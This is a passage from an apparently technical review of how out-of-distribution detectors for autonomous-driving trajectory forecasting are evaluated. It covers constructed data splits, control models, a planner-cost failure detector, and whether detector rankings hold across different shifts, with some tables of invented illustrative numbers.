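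The other is to match cases by speed, which matters for Argoverse because the turn rule depends on speed. Suppose right-turning cars average 6 m/s over the observed past, other traffic averages 10 m/s, and both groups have a standard deviation of 4 m/s. A score that only flags slow cars would have an AUROC of 0.76 without detecting any turns. The researcher can instead pair each right-turning car with a kept car whose speed is within 0.5 m/s, and calculate the AUROC on these pairs, where speed alone gives a value close to 0.5. Left turns at the same speed are especially good matches, because those cars are also braking for a junction. Some right turns will have no close match, so the paper should report how many were dropped.

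### A smaller training set

The fourth objection is that the smaller training set could by itself raise the error. The random removal in the middle row of the invented example controls for this. This control matters most for De Vita and colleagues' speed rule, which removes at least half of Argoverse. It would also have tested whether losing data caused their unstable results, because a random sample of the same size would have the usual mix of speeds.

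A smaller training set doesn't always increase the error on removed cases. As Li and colleagues enlarged the training set, errors fell on ordinary materials and on compounds with five or more elements. But ALIGNN's error on fluorine compounds rose as the training set grew from about 100 to 100,000 materials without fluorine. In a larger database, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to one million materials. The models were learning the remaining chemistry more closely, but what they learned did not carry over to the fluorine and hydrogen compounds.

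Another check is to train the model on a quarter, a half and all of the remaining data. If the error on removed right turns falls along with the error on kept cases, the model can probably generalize to those turns from the remaining data. A flat or rising error on the turns is better evidence that the model needs examples of the pattern itself.

Training time can have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues trained boosted trees on data without fluorine compounds, the error on those compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose, while the error on ordinary materials kept falling. A researcher who stops training when validation error on the kept cases is lowest may therefore train long past the best point for the removed cases. The main model and its controls need the same stopping rule, or a difference in training time could be mistaken for an effect of the missing pattern.

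### Removing the pattern in steps

Complete removal and a control model test only the two ends of a range. Removing 0%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the pattern also shows how the error changes between them. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 right turns, and the researcher keeps the total size of the training set constant by dropping other cases where necessary. The table uses invented errors to show three possible results.

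| Right turns removed | Right turns left | minFDE, sudden rise | minFDE, gradual rise | minFDE, hardly any rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1.50 m | 1.50 m | 1.50 m |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.52 m | 1.60 m | 1.50 m |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1.60 m | 1.85 m | 1.51 m |
| 100% | 0 | 2.10 m | 2.10 m | 1.53 m |

If the error rises suddenly, a thousand examples are nearly enough and the harm comes from having none, so results from the split would be of little use for judging behaviour that is merely rare. If the error rises gradually, having no examples is the extreme case of having too few, and the split is also informative about rare behaviour. If the error hardly rises at all, the model can predict right turns without training on the focal agents' right turns, perhaps because it has learned from flipped left turns or from neighbouring agents.

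The steps also reveal errors in the removal rule. The Argoverse turn rule misses slow turns, so removing every turn it finds may still leave many real turns in training. If the rule finds only 60% of them, the supposedly complete removal is closer to the 50% row than to the last row. A researcher who expects a sudden rise and doesn't see one should check the remaining data for turns the rule missed.

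This takes a lot of computing power, since four steps with five runs each add up to 20 training runs for one pattern. A researcher with less computing power could train a smaller model for the intermediate steps, or run only the 0% and 100% steps several times.

### What the published splits report

Few published splits include these controls. The table lists the most direct evidence on whether the removed cases were new to the model and whether the missing examples mattered.

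| Split | Evidence reported |
|---|---|
| nuScenes, speed and roundabouts (Itkina and Kochenderfer) | A rise in CoverNet's error, but none of the five controls |
| Argoverse, turns and speed (De Vita and colleagues) | None of the five controls |
| Human3.6M and CMU, activities (Bourached and colleagues) | A classifier that distinguishes the actions, but no control model |
| CARNOVEL, kinds of road (Filos and colleagues) | Better driving as the agent receives more demonstrations, which resembles removal in steps |
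| nuPlan, rarer scenario types (Wang and colleagues) | Removal of only 5% of the data, so training-set size should matter little |
| Waymo, risky scenes (Stoler and colleagues) | A random split of the same size |

De Vita and colleagues could run a good control without training another forecasting model, because they already have one HiVT trained without right turns and another trained without left turns. Each model can serve as the control for the turns left out of the other's training data. Both models would score the same turns. If the score depends on novelty, right turns should rank higher under the model trained without them, and left turns should rank higher under the other one. If right turns rank equally high under both, the score depends on some other property of right turns. The comparison should use each turn's rank among the test cases, because the two models may put their scores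 on different scales.

### Novelty and harm

The fifth objection, which applies even to a perfectly controlled split, is that a manoeuvre's unfamiliarity to the model does not determine how dangerous it is. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues give the example of a car in the next lane that the model predicts will drive straight on. The mistake is dangerous if the car turns into the self-driving car's lane. If it turns the other way, the forecast is just as wrong in metres, but the self-driving car has more room than predicted.

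Their detector raises an alarm only when a mistake makes the situation worse for the self-driving car's planner. The planner uses a cost, a number that is higher for less safe or less comfortable outcomes.

1. The forecasting model produces M possible futures for each nearby road user.
2. The planner calculates the cost of each future at every time step.
3. When a time step arrives, the detector calculates the cost of what actually happened.
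4. It raises an alarm if that cost is at least as high as nearly all of the M predicted costs.

The more futures the detector samples, the lower the false-alarm rate it can guarantee. Suppose an anomaly is an actual cost in the top 5% of the model's predicted distribution, and the detector raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as every sampled cost. If the actual cost is below the top 5%, each sample has at least a 5% chance of exceeding it. The probability of a false alarm, which requires that none of the M samples exceed it, is therefore at most 0.95^M, or 4.9% for M = 59. But this choice gives almost no guarantee about missed anomalies, because Farid and colleagues' bounds on false alarms and missed anomalies always add up to 100%.

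They tested the detector on 2,568 short stretches of driving from nuPlan, with their own planner in control. They had labelled harmful forecasting mistakes by looking at plots of predicted and actual paths, without using the costs. Only 3.5% of the stretches contained a harmful mistake. The next table compares their detector with one based on time to collision and one that flags motion that was unlikely under the forecasting model, each at its best threshold.

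| Detector | AUROC | Harmless stretches flagged | Harmful mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's cost | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Unlikely motion | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

At these rates, the cost-based detector would raise about 210 false alarms and 83 correct ones over the whole test, and the detector of unlikely motion about 1,140 false alarms and 68 correct ones. On recordings of human driving without collisions, the detector of unlikely motion flagged 58.5% of the stretches, compared with 5.4% to 6.4% for the cost-based detector. These figures depend on the thresholds, but they show that road users often do something unexpected without creating danger.

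This comparison does not settle the objection to constructed splits. The labels marked harmful mistakes, which the cost-based detector is meant to find. The detector of unlikely motion also differs from an OOD score computed from the observed past, because it compares a forecast with what happened next, and a car can do something unlikely in a situation that the training data cover well.

The cost-based detector has to wait for the same comparison, whereas an OOD detector that uses only the observed past does not. Engineers can also use an OOD detector to decide which recordings to collect. Whether a mistake is harmful also depends on the planner. If a new planner leaves larger gaps between cars, some mistakes stop being harmful, and the researcher has to relabel the test cases, although the set of held-out turns stays the same.

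The task determines which kinds of novelty matter. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a bed in a kitchen. A program that classifies rooms should flag the scene as strange, but one that recognises objects should recognise the bed. For a planner, an unfamiliar turn matters if the turning car comes near the planner's intended path.

A constructed split can also label whether each case involves a harmful forecasting mistake. Suppose the test set has 1,000 removed right turns, 80 of which involve a harmful mistake, and 10,000 kept cases, 300 of which do. A perfect detector of right turns would have an AUROC of 1, but 920 of its 1,000 alarms would be for turns without a harmful mistake, and it would miss 300 of the 380 harmful mistakes.

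## Whether a method's result on one split holds on another

A control model can show whether a detector responds to the missing pattern on one split, but not whether that detector would also be a good choice for a different kind of unfamiliar case. The table gives the AUROC of detectors tested on at least two sets of OOD cases. Ranges cover several datasets, forecasting models or driving tasks.

| Detector | Constructed splits | Altered motion | Recorded shift (Shifts) | Collisions (Highway) |
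|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAP, evidence | nuScenes: speed 0.955, roundabouts 0.838 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten, disagreement | nuScenes: speed 0.913, roundabouts 0.553 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten, leading probability | nuScenes: speed 0.240, roundabouts 0.777 | – | – | – |
| Gradient score | Argoverse: right turns 0.713, left turns 0.703, speed 0.792 | – | 0.710 | 0.958–0.999 |
| Isolation forest | Argoverse: right turns 0.610, left turns 0.532, speed 0.654 | – | – | 0.679–0.991 |
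| Kernel density estimation | Argoverse: right turns 0.561, left turns 0.552, speed 0.708 | – | – | – |
| One-class SVM | Argoverse: right turns 0.564, left turns 0.528, speed 0.616 | – | – | – |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | – | – | 0.500 | 0.643–0.999 |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | – | 0.62–0.81 | 0.568 | – |
| Mode-aware CUSUM | – | 0.77–0.95 | – | – |
| DC-MMD | – | 0.84–0.93 | – | – |

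Most of the cells are empty. Only the gradient score has results on both a constructed split and a recorded shift.

### What a fall in AUROC can mean

The two nuScenes splits are the easiest to compare, because Itkina and Kochenderfer used the same dataset and type of forecasting model for both. The detection score for disagreement within the ensemble of ten falls from 0.913 on the speed split to 0.553 on the roundabout split. Noisy labels on the roundabout split explain some of this drop, but if they were the only cause, every detector's lead over chance would shrink by the same proportion. ISAP keeps 74% of its lead and the ensemble keeps 13%, so something else about the change of split also hurt the ensemble. The ensemble's members also had less than a third as many training cases for the roundabout split.

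The order of the methods can be compared with Spearman's rank correlation. For n methods, with d the difference between a method's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A Spearman correlation (ρ) of 1 means the same order on both splits, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The four scores based on evidence or disagreement have the same order on both splits, although the two ensembles are practically tied on roundabouts. With the five scores based on the leading probability included, Σd² is 106 and ρ is 0.12. Of the ensemble's two scores, disagreement is better on the speed split but much worse on roundabouts.

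The latent Gaussian mixture's results are harder to compare. It scored 0.78 and 0.81 in Guo and Su's 2025 tests on altered motion, and 0.568 when Wiederer and colleagues tested it on Shifts. The forecasting model, the datasets and the origin of the OOD cases all differ, so it is unclear which of them causes the gap. In their 2026 paper, Guo and Su describe detectors that score single frames or need a model's internal features as "not directly comparable" with their own. That is reasonable, but it also weakens the comparison with the latent mixture that they include in their results.

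The gradient score looks more consistent, with 0.710 on Shifts and between 0.703 and 0.792 on Argoverse. It came first on both datasets, but De Vita and colleagues compared it with different detectors on each. On Shifts they used the latent mixture and older published methods, and on Argoverse they used an isolation forest, kernel density estimation and a one-class SVM. We therefore can't check whether a ranking of several detectors on one dataset holds on the other.

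Even on Argoverse, the order of the other three detectors changes between splits. The isolation forest is the best of them on right turns, and kernel density estimation is the best on left turns and speed. The isolation forest scores 0.610 on right turns but 0.532 on left turns, although the two are nearly mirror images. This may be partly because American left turns are wider. The gap may also be noise, given how much the Argoverse results varied between runs.

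### How a split can favour a method

A detector has an advantage if it models the property that defines the split. ISAP has this advantage on the speed split because its latent space has to preserve speed. Guo and Su's error monitors have the same advantage on motion altered to raise errors.

The mode-aware CUSUM also benefits from extra information. In their main results, Guo and Su give it the full distribution of errors after the change, a setting they call an upper bound. In a revised version of the 2025 paper, its AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.895 when that distribution is unknown. The latent mixture, which never receives this information, scored 0.81 with the forecasting model FQA. If the 0.95 also comes from FQA, as the matching figure in the main results suggests, the extra information accounts for about 40% of the CUSUM's lead over the latent mixture.

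Researchers who build both the detector and the split make many choices that can affect the result, such as the pattern, the threshold and the size of any gap. Suppose a new detector is no better than the old one, but chance gives its lead a standard deviation of 0.03 across splits. The largest lead over five unrelated splits will average about 0.035, so a paper that reported only that split would appear to show a small improvement. Nothing in these papers suggests that anyone discarded unfavourable splits, but using a split made by somebody else removes the doubt. De Vita and colleagues did not build Shifts, so their 14-point lead on it is less open to this objection than their results on Argoverse.

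A method can also gain an advantage by being tuned on OOD cases. Wiederer and colleagues chose the number of components in their Gaussian mixture from eight candidates, using a development set of 36,605 sequences, of which 9,569 are OOD. With that many sequences, the sampling error in the AUROC is only about 0.3 percentage points if the sequences are independent, so the choice was probably not just luck. But the development and test sets contain the same kinds of shift, namely rain and new cities, and the best number of components for those may not be the best for a split that removes right turns.

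Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) found in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that this kind of tuning can reverse a ranking in image classification. They compared their POD detector with the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class centre. When they trained on a tenth of the data and tuned neither detector on OOD cases, POD did better on ten of 16 tests. After they tuned the Mahalanobis detector on OOD cases, POD did better on only six.

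Any detector can look good when compared with only a few baselines. ISAP leads the speed split only because the comparison leaves out simple rules based on distance or speed. The AUROC also depends on whether higher or lower scores are treated as the warning sign. For the Highway tests, De Vita and colleagues set the baselines so that higher scores indicate collisions, "resolving prior inverted AUROC results", which helped the baselines rather than the new detector. But if researchers use the test labels to choose the direction, the AUROC can never fall below 0.5, and a failure like CoverNet's on fast vehicles would look like a success.

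### The case for a targeted split

A split that suits a detector can still fairly test what the detector is meant to do. If an engineer needs an alarm for speeds above the training range, a speed split is the right test, and a poor result on roundabouts doesn't matter. ISAP is meant to distinguish unfamiliar driving from unfamiliar roads, so testing it required one split for each.

Tajwar and colleagues' conclusion supports this defence. They argue that OOD detection is too broad a problem for one method to perform best in every case, and they recommend more specific settings. One of their examples is the held-out-class test that Ahmed and Courville proposed for images, which resembles a constructed split.

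The defence works only for claims as narrow as the test. Itkina and Kochenderfer conclude that ISAP outperforms established techniques, including ensembles, in uncertainty estimation, a broader claim than one about speed and roundabouts. Even the narrow claim needs a second test, since a result on fast vehicles in nuScenes may not hold for fast vehicles elsewhere. Testing ISAP on the Argoverse speed split and the gradient score on the nuScenes speed split would be a good start.

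### Rankings of detectors on images

Tajwar and colleagues paired three image collections for training with seven for testing, leaving out pairs with overlapping classes. This gave 16 tests, which all used the same type of network and no OOD cases for tuning. They compared POD and three established detectors. The simplest of the three uses the classifier's highest class probability as its confidence. ODIN does the same after rescaling the network's outputs and slightly altering the image. The Mahalanobis detector scales distances by the spread of the features. The table gives the number of tests on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

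| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN better than confidence | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis better than confidence | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis better than ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

With all the training data, the order of the detectors varies between tests but is far from random. Two of the 16 tests picked at random give the same order for Mahalanobis and ODIN 60% of the time, and for ODIN and confidence 77% of the time. A single test is therefore weak evidence about which detector will do better on the next one, but results on a dozen tests are useful.

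The amount of training data changes the ranking of detectors more than the choice of test does. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's decline to the difficulty of estimating the spread of many features from few examples. The latent Gaussian mixture could have the same problem on a constructed split, because it must estimate about 50,000 distinct covariance values. A splitting rule that removes most of the training data would put the mixture at a disadvantage to simpler detectors, whichever pattern is held out.

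Tajwar and colleagues also made two artificial datasets of points on a plane to show why rankings can reverse. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier gives them extremely high confidence, so confidence has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. CoverNet's high confidence on fast vehicles may be a similar failure.

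In the other dataset, the OOD points lie near the boundary, where confidence is low, but a few stray training points lie close to them. Confidence has an AUROC of 1 and distance only 0.325. In traffic, a few unusual trajectories left in the training data could also weaken a distance-based detector.

These results are from 2021, and newer detectors may be more consistent. But the artificial examples don't depend on any particular network, so better networks alone would not remove the problem.

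### Robustness to altered and unaltered images

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied classification accuracy rather than detection in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluating 204 models in 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, for example by adding noise or simulated fog, and natural if the images are unmodified, as in a new collection of photographs of the same classes. By this definition, Guo and Su's altered motion is synthetic, while recorded shifts and constructed splits are both natural.

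Comparing accuracy on the shifted images alone would favour models that are simply better classifiers. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the trend:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images).

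Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If the trend predicts shifted-image scores of 70% for A and 80% for B, then A's effective robustness is +5 points and B's is −4, although B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

Robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. Some robustness to synthetic shifts did transfer. On two tests with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But this training also lowered ordinary accuracy. Among models with the same network design, it left accuracy on those frames 8.5 points lower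 than standard training did on one test and 0.7 points lower on the other.

The result gives reason to doubt that a detector's success on altered motion will carry over to snow or a new city. It is weaker evidence about constructed splits, because they use real recordings. Selecting the cases can also distort a comparison, as in ImageNet-A, one of the natural tests. It contains only photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 score near chance on them, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models. A forecasting test built from one model's worst errors could be distorted in the same way.

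This evidence is also old, since it concerns models from before mid-2020. The method is still useful for forecasting, where a model with a smaller error on ordinary traffic usually has a smaller error on unfamiliar traffic too.

### Four forecasting models on three splits

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained the same motion forecasting models on several constructed splits. They divided about 45,000 Waymo scenes in four ways, one of them random, and held out 15% for testing each time.

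- **Background agents:** They held out the scenes with the most road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the focal agent, and deleted those road users from the test scenes. This split therefore alters scenes as well as holding them out.
- **Risk:** They held out the scenes with the highest risk scores, using a version of the SafeShift score calculated from the focal agent's point of view.
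- **Road layout:** They turned each map into a graph, grouped the graphs into ten clusters, and held out the clusters that stood apart most clearly. These contain mostly long, straight roads.

The experiments covered four published models and a small reference model that receives only the focal agent's past, not the map or other road users. The table gives the minFDE in metres for six guesses on the test scenes.

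| Model | Random | Background agents | Risk | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.33 | 2.94 | 2.36 | 2.93 |
| AutoBot | 2.50 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 3.46 |
| MTR | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.52 | 3.49 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.33 | 5.45 | 4.14 | 4.56 |
| Reference | 10.69 | 12.76 | 11.29 | 7.68 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, so ρ is 1 for every pair of splits. Shared test scenes don't explain this. Most pairs of test sets have 8% or 9% of their combined scenes in common, which is about what two random 15% samples would share. The background and risk sets share only 1%.

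The models' ranking depends more on the measure than on the split. AutoBot is second by minFDE on every split, but by minADE it is fourth on three splits and last on the road-layout split. It also has the lowest collision rate on all four. Its minADE on the random split, 2.45 metres, is nearly as large as its minFDE, whereas the other models' minADE is less than 40% of their minFDE. Either AutoBot's intermediate positions are unusually poor or they were scored incorrectly.

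Navarro and colleagues combine five measures into two scores. Quality compares a model's errors with those of the reference model, and stability compares them with the same model's errors on the random split. Wayformer and AutoBot have the two highest average quality scores and the two lowest average stability scores, and the correlation between the two rankings is ρ = −0.8. A paper could therefore call the same model the most or the least robust on the same splits, depending on which score it reports.

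The stability score is also easy to misread because it averages results on the kept and held-out scenes. Wayformer's stability on the risk split is 1.033, slightly better than no change, even though its minFDE is 11% higher on the risky scenes than on the kept ones. Its error on the kept scenes is lower than on the random split, which offsets the higher error on the risky scenes.

Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split and attribute all the differences to the shift. But judging by their results, training runs seem to vary a good deal. Each split divides the same 45,000 scenes into a kept and a held-out part, yet the reference model's minFDE, averaged over all the scenes, is about 10.6 metres for the random split and 8.0 metres for the road-layout split. Removing some straight roads from training is unlikely to cut this average by a quarter. AutoBot's lead of 0.03 metres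 over MTR on the road-layout split could easily disappear in another run.

The ranking of forecasting models is much less stable between datasets. When Yao and colleagues tested four models trained on Argoverse 2 on Waymo, the rank correlation between the minADEs on the two datasets was −0.4 for one guess and 0.2 for six. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that a ranking found on several splits of one dataset may not hold on another dataset. Navarro and colleagues did not test any recorded shifts or OOD detectors.

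### An experiment on constructed and recorded shifts

A direct test would run the same detectors, with the same forecasting model, on both constructed splits and recorded shifts. The Shifts dataset is well suited to this because it already has a large training set and labelled recorded shifts.

1. Train one model on all the dry Moscow data. Train three more without right turns, left turns or high speeds, using rules that measure heading change and speed separately. Repeat each training run five times.
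2. Fit at least eight detectors to every model, including an ensemble, the latent mixture, the gradient score and a simple range check. Choose their settings without any OOD cases.
3. Test the three reduced models on the patterns removed from their training data. Test the complete model separately on Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv, rain and snow, with dry recordings for the cities and Moscow recordings for the weather where there are enough of them.
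4. Rank the detectors on each of the seven tests, and calculate ρ for all 21 pairs of tests.

This takes 20 training runs, plus more for the ensembles. The recorded shifts need no extra training because the complete model is used for all four. Eight detectors are a sensible minimum. With only four, two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24, while with eight, a correlation above about 0.74 between the rankings is unlikely to be chance.

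Correlating the rankings from repeated runs of the same test shows how high ρ could be. If two runs on right turns agree only at 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between right turns and snow is nearly as high as the data allow. The main comparison is then between the average ρ for pairs of recorded shifts and the average for pairs of one constructed and one recorded test. If the averages are similar, a constructed split predicts the ranking on snow about as well as another recorded shift does. If the average is near zero for the mixed pairs but high for the recorded pairs, constructed splits are a poor way to choose a detector for new cities and weather, though they would still test detection of the patterns they hold out.

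Rank correlation alone can hide the practical cost of a wrong choice, as these invented AUROCs for six detectors show.

| Detector | Right turns | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Choosing a detector by its result on a constructed split can be hardly better than picking at random, even when ρ is 0.66, as it is here. An engineer who chose detector A for its result on right turns would get an AUROC of 0.61 on snow, compared with 0.66 for the best detector and an average of 0.60 for all six. The experiment should therefore also report how much AUROC is lost by choosing the detector that does best on each constructed split.

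De Vita and colleagues could do a small part of this without training another forecasting model. They already have a trained encoder for Shifts and three standard detectors from their Argoverse tests. Fitting those detectors to the Shifts encoder would fill three of the empty cells and give one ranking of four detectors on both kinds of shift.
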